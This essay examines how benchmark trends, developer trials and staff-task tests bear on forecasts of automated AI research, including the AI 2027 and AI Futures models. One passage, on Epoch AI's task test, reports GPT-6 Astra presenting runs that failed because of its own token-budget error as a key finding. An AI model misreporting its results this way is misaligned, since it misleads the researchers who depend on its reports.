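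Measuring rates in percentage points also creates a problem. Suppose maintainers always accept half as many solutions as pass the tests. If the automatic score rises from 40% to 80%, theirs rises from 20% to 40%. Their gain is 20 points smaller, even though the ratio between the two scores hasn't changed. Time horizons avoid this problem, but here they depend heavily on the oldest model. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the automatic horizon grew about twelvefold and the maintainers' horizon fourfold. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onward, they grew by factors of only 1.6 and 1.3, respectively. METR's confidence interval for the difference in doubling times is more than 13 years wide, and METR draws no firm conclusion from it.

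Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* takes a more pessimistic view of the same data, concluding that models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. The essay left out one model at a time, fitted flat and rising lines to the others, and compared how well each line predicted the missing acceptance rate. The flat line did better, with an average squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. But with five noisy points, a flat line can easily predict better even when the real trend is upward. Commenters also objected to the choice of models, which mixes top-of-the-range ones with cheaper ones and leaves out the stronger releases that followed Claude Sonnet 4.5.

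METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, since each had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The review is strong evidence that automatic tests overstated how much finished work the models of 2024 and 2025 could deliver. But the newest model in the comparison is more than a year old, so the review can't show whether the gap has since narrowed.

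### Developers working with and without AI

Researchers can also test what benchmark ability is worth by measuring whether AI saves people time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

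Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's benchmark, and many tasks in the trial were about that long. METR suspects that the difference between automatic and holistic grading explains part of this mismatch. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They complained that the AI didn't use unwritten knowledge about the project.

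Other likely causes have little to do with grading. The developers knew their code unusually well, which left less for an assistant to add, and the projects were very large. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial measures how long a person takes with AI's help, not what a model can finish alone. It also has no comparison group of tidy tasks, so it can't isolate the effect of messiness on either level or rate.

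METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, who together completed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These estimates are more favorable to AI than those from the first trial, but both intervals include no effect.

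METR calls the new data only very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long any one task took. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the time AI saved.

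*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found support for this. Time savings were about 6% overall but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, which are the ones they had most reason to hold back.

Better models may be only part of the reason for the change. Critics in *You're gonna need a bigger boat* attribute much of the practical progress of 2025 to Claude Code and Codex, the software that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models use to work on code. They complain that METR's benchmark tests don't use either.

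Data from ordinary work don't depend on developers agreeing to give up AI, but they lack a control group. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long engineers' AI-assisted output would have taken without AI. It treats the result as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of such evidence, cites figures that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster than those gains. That would fit a lasting gap between code that runs and code that a project can safely use, though a company's own customer data can't establish the cause.

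The trials may also underrepresent open-ended work. In the first trial, METR asked developers to submit tasks of no more than two hours or to break up longer ones. One participant recalls in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* submitting neatly packaged, well-scoped tasks and leaving out large, open-ended ones, even though AI might have saved more time on those. Experienced developers had therefore already defined and divided up much of the work in the first trial before timing began.

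## How uneven AI abilities are across kinds of work

Programming scores are a good guide to how well a model can do the rest of AI research only if its abilities at different kinds of work rise and fall together.

Many researchers describe AI as having a jagged profile, meaning that a model is far better at some kinds of work than at others that people find equally hard. This description became popular through a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, who gave some consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, these consultants worked faster and produced better answers than those without access. On a business case that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those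 without.

A model that scores 98% on a mathematics test and 65% on office work doesn't necessarily have a jagged profile, because the office work may simply be harder for everyone. Comparing the two scores requires a human standard, such as how long skilled people take or what an employer expects of them. If a model's results in mathematics and coding predicted how well it would design experiments, that would be evidence against a jagged profile, and there would be little need to test experiment design separately.

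### One scale for many benchmarks

Benchmark scores are fairly predictable from one another. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and Epoch AI uses this to merge many benchmarks into a single scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The statistics behind the scale give each AI model one number for its ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The predicted score is:

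score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If two invented benchmarks have difficulties of 150 and 165 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 160 should score 73% on the first and 38% on the second, and a model with an ability of 165 should score 82% and 50%. Fitting the scale means finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Two models can be placed on the same scale without being tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

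This formula fits a jagged model poorly. If a model scored 82% on the first invented benchmark but only 20% on the second, the first score would imply an ability of 165 and the second about 151. The index would fall somewhere in between and describe neither score well.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174, five points above the previous high, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That month Epoch AI also changed its statistical method so it could estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It puts the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and the chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%.

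Scores could rise together even without a single underlying ability, because newer models have generally had more training of every kind and so score higher on almost everything. Children's height and vocabulary also increase together, but among children of the same age, height is a poor guide to vocabulary. A stricter test is to compare models with similar overall scores and check whether they are equally good at each kind of work.

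Benchmarks show real but modest differences between fields. Epoch AI also calculates versions of the index for separate fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra initially scored 166 overall, two points ahead of Fable 5.1. It scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Record scores on the main index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Astra's six-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress, if the scales are comparable.

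GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, showed a similar weakness on a separate benchmark. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and AI alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did poorly at software engineering.

A forecaster could tolerate gaps of a few months. But the ECI combines only existing benchmarks, which consist mainly of well-specified tasks, so even a perfect fit would show only that models' abilities on such tasks rise together.

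### Time horizons outside software

In 2025, METR compared time horizons across several domains. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that METR found horizons for visual computer use, in which a model works from images of the screen, to be 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures for software. A model with a five-hour horizon on METR's main tasks might have a horizon as short as three minutes when navigating a website this way.

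The growth rate was about the same in both domains, at roughly two doublings a year. The gap, a factor of 40 to 100, is about 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so computer use was 2.7 to 3.3 years behind software. If both trends continued, a forecaster who assumed that computer use had kept up with software would be about three years too early, but the error wouldn't grow.

Computer use has since improved a lot. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These times are how long the models themselves worked, so they don't show whether the three-year delay has shrunk.

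### A researcher tries to hand over his job

Judgment-heavy office work has no comparable series of time horizons. The best evidence comes from Epoch AI, which has tested models on its own staff's work three times.

Anson Ho, a researcher there, made the first attempt in early 2026. He picked three tasks that he or his colleagues had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one, and judged whether he would use the result. He then estimated when AI would have an even chance of succeeding.

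| Task | Result in early 2026 | Even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface for an economic model with more than 40 parameters | A working page with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | A readable draft with so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Part of the article copied to one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

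The publishing task is routine copying that takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy the whole text at once and went through it block by block. When Ho restarted Claude, it began reading the article from screenshots instead. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, transferred the main text but not the real footnotes.

Ho supplied the topic and data for the article, then gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The revisions added the missing graphs and links but introduced new problems. Ho finds writing an article like this easier than building the web interface, but he expects AI to master building the interface first.

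Ho also used different methods for the two forecasts. The interface is a fairly well-defined software task, so he could consult METR's trend, which pointed to a time horizon of about a day by the end of 2026. He guessed that the task would take a person several days. The article depended more on judgment, and he found no clear trend to extend for it, so he relied on intuition.

Three tasks can't represent a whole job, and Ho chose ones he expected to be relatively hard for AI. His results also predate several generations of models. Epoch AI's two later tests are broader.

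### Sixty-five percent of a rubric

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from five areas of its work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would receive, and one attempt at each task without human help. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with well-defined work.

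In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against rubrics that list the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

One failure came in an experiment on other AI models, where GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low. This budget limits how much text a model can process or write, and 22% of the runs reached the limit before returning any answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failed runs as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. The code worked and the numbers were real, so a program that checked only whether the experiment ran would have passed it. A researcher in the sparse-attention project would make the same mistake by blaming the new method for a drop in scores caused by a bug.

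Hong and colleagues saw a similar division within research planning, where models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. In graphic design, Fable 5.1 crowded too much information into one chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch AI's style. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

A score of 65% may overstate how close AI is to automating the work, because the requirements AI meets may be the easy ones. For example, a model might earn 13 of 20 points on a research plan for things like clear writing and a relevant question. If the seven missing points include a comparison needed to distinguish a real effect from a bug, a person would have to find the faults and might then have to redesign the whole experiment. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every output in the test if an employee had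 submitted it.

The time AI saves may rise slowly while scores climb, then jump when a task no longer needs checking. Hong and colleagues have already seen this with basic chart-making, which they removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates this step. Removing the solved task also lowered the average score.

### Equal on the index, unequal at work

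The third test shows that models with similar ECI scores can differ a lot in how well they do real work. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. Hong (2026) tested them and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and people again graded the work by hand. No model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

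GPT-6 Astra had also averaged 65% in October. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model gained about five points on the ECI and nothing on Epoch AI's work, while Anthropic's leading model gained eight points on the index and 17 on the work. Luck could explain part of this, because one attempt at each of about a dozen tasks gives a noisy average. But a single general ability doesn't predict a 17-point difference between models that the index rates as equal.

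The models' weaknesses were again mostly in judgment. Hong found that in research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models showed some progress, analyzing a data center as well as a contractor would.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes similar weaknesses in Fable 5.2. Mollick, who had worked on the 2023 experiment, tested the model and calls it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But when he asked it to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun, the first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. The model identified none of the problems itself, though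 it fixed each within minutes once Mollick had pointed it out.

Mollick isn't sure how to classify this. The model may have poor taste, its taste may just differ from his, or he may not have explained what he wanted. The same doubt applies to some of Epoch AI's design tasks, though not to the token-budget error, which was a mistake by any standard. Mollick also found that the model handled an open-ended request well. When he told it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students.

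### The contrast with mathematics

Models of the same generation have done mathematics that human experts had been unable to do. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and helped solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI's AI also produced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. Physicists OpenAI had appointed affirmed the computer-checked version in November 2026, according to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026). The written proof is 1,147 pages long.

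People would find these results far harder to produce than a short research report that a new employee could write. This is the clearest evidence that AI abilities are uneven across kinds of work.

Some of the contrast comes from how people use the models. A system working on a theorem can make many attempts, because a proof checker such as Lean rejects any with a faulty step. Epoch AI allowed one attempt and gave the models no way to test whether a report was good. A fairer comparison would let a model write fifty reports, but a person or a model would still have to pick the best one. Models that prefer their own work to better human work may not be able to do that.

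### What explains the gaps

Work that is easy to check usually gets more training and requires less judgment, so any of these three features could explain the pattern. The most informative cases are tasks that have some of these features but not others.

| Work | Success easy to check? | Judgment needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing an article | Yes | Little | Failed in early 2026 |
| *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, at base difficulty | Yes | Some | Best models win over 90% of runs |
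| *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game | Yes | Some | Far below expert players |
| Inventing a new training technique | Yes, but slowly | A lot | At most 15% of the human gain |

Being easy to check doesn't guarantee that AI models can do a task. The models of early 2026 failed to copy footnotes correctly, though anyone can check the result. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* (July 2026) summarizes a test in which leading models didn't improve over 30 plays of the card game *Earthborne Rangers*, which has an exact score. Models can sometimes handle unfamiliar rules, though. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that models have to figure out for themselves, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

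The software around a model can also create an apparent gap in ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the puzzles with software that let it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. The browser tools may likewise have caused some of the failures in Ho's publishing task.

The amount of training explains differences between companies better than ease of checking does. Software engineering is as easy to check for OpenAI as for Anthropic, so ease of checking can't explain why GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software. Differences in what the companies trained their models to do probably explain it. The rapid improvement in computer use also supports this explanation, because AI companies had begun building products around it by early 2026.

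This explanation is hard to test because companies rarely publish how much they train on each kind of work. Inferring heavy training from a high score and light training from a low one would make the theory impossible to refute. The *Slay the Spire* tests offer a partial check. The original game is almost ten years old, so models have trained on a lot of writing about it, while its sequel came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra still won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% at the original's, although the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Top human players win an estimated 95% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting and 85% at the original's.

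The evidence for depth of judgment comes largely from a test of AI research itself. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time but achieved only 15% of the gains from the human technique. This suggests that a lack of judgment can hold models back even when a program can score the outcome. The evidence is limited, because the test used only one paper and the models may also have been held back by how slow and expensive it was to test each idea. Checking a proof costs very little by comparison.

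On this evidence, training best explains why models from different companies have different strengths. Judgment seems a likelier explanation for the failures in experimental design that they share, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of checking. A cleaner experiment would use tasks from the same field that take people equally long, and vary the two features independently. In the sparse-attention project, the tasks might look like this:

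| | Little judgment | A lot of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Fix a bug in the attention code | Predict which of five designs worked best in training runs that have already finished |
| Hard to check | Rewrite a results summary in the team's usual style | Plan the next three months of work |

Tasks can be sorted into four types by whether they are easy to check and whether they require deep judgment. If models did well on both types that are easy to check and badly on both that are hard to check, ease of checking would be the main cause of their uneven abilities. If they did well only on the two types that require little judgment, the main cause would be depth of judgment. To measure the effect of training, researchers could train one model further on a single type of task and see whether it improved on the other three.

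Epoch AI could run a simpler version with its existing tasks by giving the models the grading rubric before they start. A large rise in scores would mean the models can do the work but can't identify the criteria for good work on their own, while little change would mean the work itself is difficult for them.

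## How forecasts turn benchmark trends into dates

The simplest way to get a date from METR's time horizons takes three numbers: the current horizon (H0), the number of months it takes to double (d), and the horizon at which AI could do the work in question (H\*). If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is:

months = d × log2(H\* / H0)

The logarithm counts the doublings. Going from 12 hours to 96 hours takes three, so at four months each the wait is a year.

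### From 12 hours to a date

In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes, the longest it had measured. In May it added a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so Opus 4.6 is a more reliable starting point for a forecast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019 and 130.8 days for models released from 2023 onward. The table counts from February 2026, when METR first listed Opus 4.6.

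| Horizon required (H\*) | Doublings needed | Date at 131 days per doubling | Date at 197 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 1.7 | October 2026 | January 2027 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | October 2028 | February 2030 |
| 100 working years | 14.0 | February 2031 | September 2033 |

Errors in the starting point have little effect on the dates. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, but an error that large shifts a date by only one doubling time, or about four months at the faster rate. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, which delays every date in the faster column by about three months.

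The choice of H\* matters much more, and no measurement determines it. Raising it from a month to 100 years delays the date by more than three and a half years at the faster rate and by five and a half at the slower one. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the nonprofit's forecasters, is unsure whether automating coding would require a one-month horizon at 80% success or a horizon of 100 years. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds over a year, because Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, more than three doublings below its 50% horizon.

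METR's tasks never require a model to choose a research problem. A forecaster who sets H\* at a month for the automation of research therefore implicitly assumes that a model able to complete month-long tasks from clear instructions can also judge what is worth a month's work, or will learn to by the same date.

A forecaster who doubts this can raise H\*. Multiplying it by 50, for example, adds 5.6 doublings, or about two years at the faster rate. A fixed multiple can correct for a constant gap between AI's coding and judgment abilities, but not for a difference in how fast they improve.

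The doubling time may also change. Kokotajlo argues that it should shrink, because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and a horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after d / (1 − r) months. With a first doubling of 4.3 months, an r of 0.9 gives 43 months, or September 2029, and an r of 0.95 gives 86 months, or spring 2033. A few years of noisy data are hardly enough to tell the two values apart. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model for this sensitivity, because changing that model's equivalent of r could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

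### Adding time for what the benchmark omits

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, came with a *Timelines Forecast* that was meant to account openly for the missing work. It estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended the time-horizon trend. The other, called benchmarks and gaps, started from RE-Bench, the set of seven research engineering problems.

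The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, guessed the highest score models could reach, and read off when models would get close to that score. They then listed what a model at that level would still lack.

| Gap | What the model must still be able to do |
|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete projects that take people much longer than a day |
| Engineering complexity | Work in large bodies of code with many connected parts |
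| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that depend on one another |
| Specialization | Work on a leading AI company's own code and methods |
| Cost and speed | Do all this cheaply and quickly enough to run many copies |
| Other | Overcome any difficulty missing from the list |

The forecasters estimated how long crossing each gap would take at the current pace of progress, with a range for their uncertainty. A simulation drew a value from each range, added the values, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research along the way. For example, hypothetical gaps of 12, 6 and 3 months add up to 21 months, or 10.5 months if AI doubled the speed of research throughout. METR's trend could guide the estimate for the time-horizon gap, but the other estimates rested mainly on the forecasters' judgment.

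The gap for feedback loops directly corrects for the benchmark's use of well-specified tasks. None of the gaps covers problem selection, since a superhuman coder doesn't have to choose research questions. *AI 2027* dealt with research taste in a separate forecast of what would happen after coding was automated.

People who agreed on the list still disagreed about the date. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* (2025), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports medians of 2028 for Eli Lifland, 2027 for Nikola Jurkovic and 2032 for three FutureSearch forecasters combined. The 80% ranges were wide, and Lifland's ran from 2025 to beyond 2050. He also moved his forecast to 2030 to allow for factors outside the model. FutureSearch expected the gaps to be harder to close. Even a well-defined project, such as making one low-level program run faster, involves deciding which approach to try first, dividing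 the work among AI agents and combining their results.

*Comments on AI 2027* raises the more basic objection that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps after AI has crossed the ones they listed. A reply there concedes that researchers once thought chess would require general intelligence, but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal. The catch-all gap in the list allows for such surprises, though its length can only be a guess.

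### Can tasks with ready-made tests stand for research?

In 2025, a commenter on a long critique of the *AI 2027* timelines asked what separated an AI that could complete a year-long project from one that could automate AI research. Another replied that the tasks are hugely different, because METR's software tasks come with clear specifications and, in effect, with tests already written. The second commenter added that a time-horizon curve based on writing, graphic design or forecasting would look drastically different. This commenter accepted METR's curve as a reasonable basis for a forecast, but thought that getting from the curve to full automation required many more assumptions, and didn't expect AI to complete year-long projects and fully automate research in the same year.

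The defender pointed to early work comparing several fields, in which METR's software trend looked about average. The critic replied that those fields were nowhere near a fair sample of the tasks needed to automate AI research. The defender agreed, and accepted that the concern about well-specified tasks remained. Settling it would take data from real research work and better models of how AI speeds up that work. But the defender thought a wide enough range of benchmarks would still be informative. If AI outperformed people on all of them, at task lengths that should leave people only a tenth of the labor, and research still wasn't automated, the explanation would have to be something strange.

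The strange thing could simply be judgment. Adding more fields doesn't test judgment if people choose the problem and write the test in every field. The defender's argument is stronger against the view that software is a special case, because similar growth in many fields makes it less likely that METR happened to pick an unusually fast one.

In a separate exchange, a reader suggested that, if models don't generalize well, *AI 2027* describes a weaker superhuman coder that is reliable on tasks with clean feedback but struggles with open-ended ones. The reply was that the predicted AI could automate even messy, open-ended research engineering, and that the forecast included an attempt to account for the gap between the two. The milestone therefore includes messy work, but the time-horizon method accounts for it only through H\*, and the benchmarks-and-gaps method accounts for it through durations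 that the forecasters had to guess.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single simulation of a leading AI company. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company trains with twice the computing power and its software becomes three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold. More effective compute makes AI better at research, and that research makes the software more efficient.

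People and AI agents supply the coding labor. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. Extra labor has diminishing returns because programmers working in parallel get in one another's way, so a hundredfold increase counts as only about tenfold. The model then combines labor with experimental computing power to get X, the rate at which the company completes experiments. If both inputs have equal weight, a simplification made here, the formula is:

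X = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is experimental computing power and L is coding labor, both measured relative to today and adjusted for diminishing returns. The default value of ρ is −0.155, so neither input can fully make up for a shortage of the other. With a hundred times the coding labor and no extra computing power, L is 10 and C is 1, and the company completes only about 2.9 times as many experiments.

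Research taste multiplies the value of those experiments:

research effort = taste × X

The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of about 3.7. If everyone at the example company had that much taste, its research effort would rise to about 10.6 times today's. Better taste increases research effort without extra computing power, so the AI Futures Project expects it to drive most of any rapid acceleration after coding is automated. The last step converts research effort into more efficient software, with each improvement harder to find than the one before.

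AI's taste is measured on the same scale and rises as effective compute grows. In the model, AI replaces the weakest human researchers first, and the company's taste is the average over the people and AI systems doing the work. One reader objected that an average understates the contribution of the best researchers, because they set directions for everyone else. The forecasters agreed that a different way of combining researchers would be better, but they hadn't had time to build one. The model also assigns fixed shares of computing power to training, experiments and AI coders. So although it includes problem selection and experimental taste, it leaves almost no room for AI to get better at prioritization or leading teams.

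The model gives dates for five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the project's best researcher in taste and automate all of its AI R&D |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the distance between the best and the median |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
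| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice the distance between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

METR's trend largely determines the date of the first milestone. The wait for the second depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automated, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. If the best researcher's taste is worth 3.7 times the median, the third milestone requires taste worth about 51 times the median (3.7³), before applying the model's upper limits on taste. No human researcher has ever been near that level, so nobody can check whether the scale still makes sense there.

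For the original taste parameters, the forecasters estimated the speed of improvement from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on various other measures. This assumes that taste behaves like skills that are easier to measure. The forecasters compared the shape of the human scale with a survey of only 12 people. None of these parameters came from testing AI on research. With Lifland's median estimates, improvements in taste alone wouldn't produce runaway progress, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, successive doublings became faster.

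The new model's date for a superhuman coder was about five years later than that of a comparable version of the *AI 2027* model. About two of those years came from giving less weight to help from AI before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had mistakenly ignored that software improvements get harder to find. New parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and including computing power for experiments each added about a year. The AI Futures Project says these modeling changes shifted its views more than new evidence did.

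### Extending speedups instead of horizons

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its latest revision, in August 2026, the AI Futures Project addressed the weakness of H\* by acknowledging that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other ways of dating the milestone and gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI's help.

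A simplified version assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. If today's uplift is U0 and an Automated Coder corresponds to U\*, the wait is:

months = d × log2((U\* − 1) / (U0 − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is 2 today, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every 5 months, and that the threshold is an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the date is May 2028. With the full model's threshold of 32, it would be September 2028.

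Uplift avoids part of the problem with benchmark tasks because it concerns engineers' real work, including vague requests and code that others must review. It also has a more natural threshold. But estimates of current uplift vary widely. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, based on METR's trials with developers, is 1.04, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4 in April 2026. If his other numbers stay the same, the forecast date is spring 2030 with the lower estimate and September 2027 with the higher one. The estimated doubling time also relies on employee surveys, and developers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The forecasters point out that a constant bias would affect the doubling time less than the level of uplift, but they can't be sure the bias is constant.

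The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. So far, that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it first automated coding.

Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simplified model's results before he set his uplift parameters. In addition, none of the three methods measures research taste.

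The revision did change the taste parameters, after P-Zero Research shared early results from a test of taste. Lifland raised his estimate of a top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 times the median and assumed AI's taste would improve slightly faster. He and Kokotajlo still disagree about the dates, though they use the same model. In a discussion of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland called it somewhat concerning that the gap between their forecasts had stayed about the same.

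METR's simpler model of February 2026 treats taste and coding as one skill and forecasts that AI will automate 99% of AI R&D in about 2032. It has fewer uncertain parameters, but it can't represent a period in which AI writes all the code while people still choose the experiments.

### When progress would sustain itself

Automating research doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate, since ideas may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. Their condition uses elasticities, which measure how many percent one quantity changes when another rises by 1%:

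E1 + E2 × E3 > 1

E1 is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new algorithmic improvements. In most industries it is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. E2 is the effect of AI's capabilities on that rate, and E3 is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities. Multiplying E2 by E3 gives the strength of the feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds better algorithms.

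With invented values of 0.4 for E1, 0.2 for E2 and 2 for E3, the total is 0.8, and progress slows down unless people or computing power are added. If AI became twice as useful for research, E2 would double to 0.4, the total would rise to 1.2, and progress would accelerate by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues then rearrange the condition so that it uses available data. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that progress becomes self-sustaining if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet the condition.

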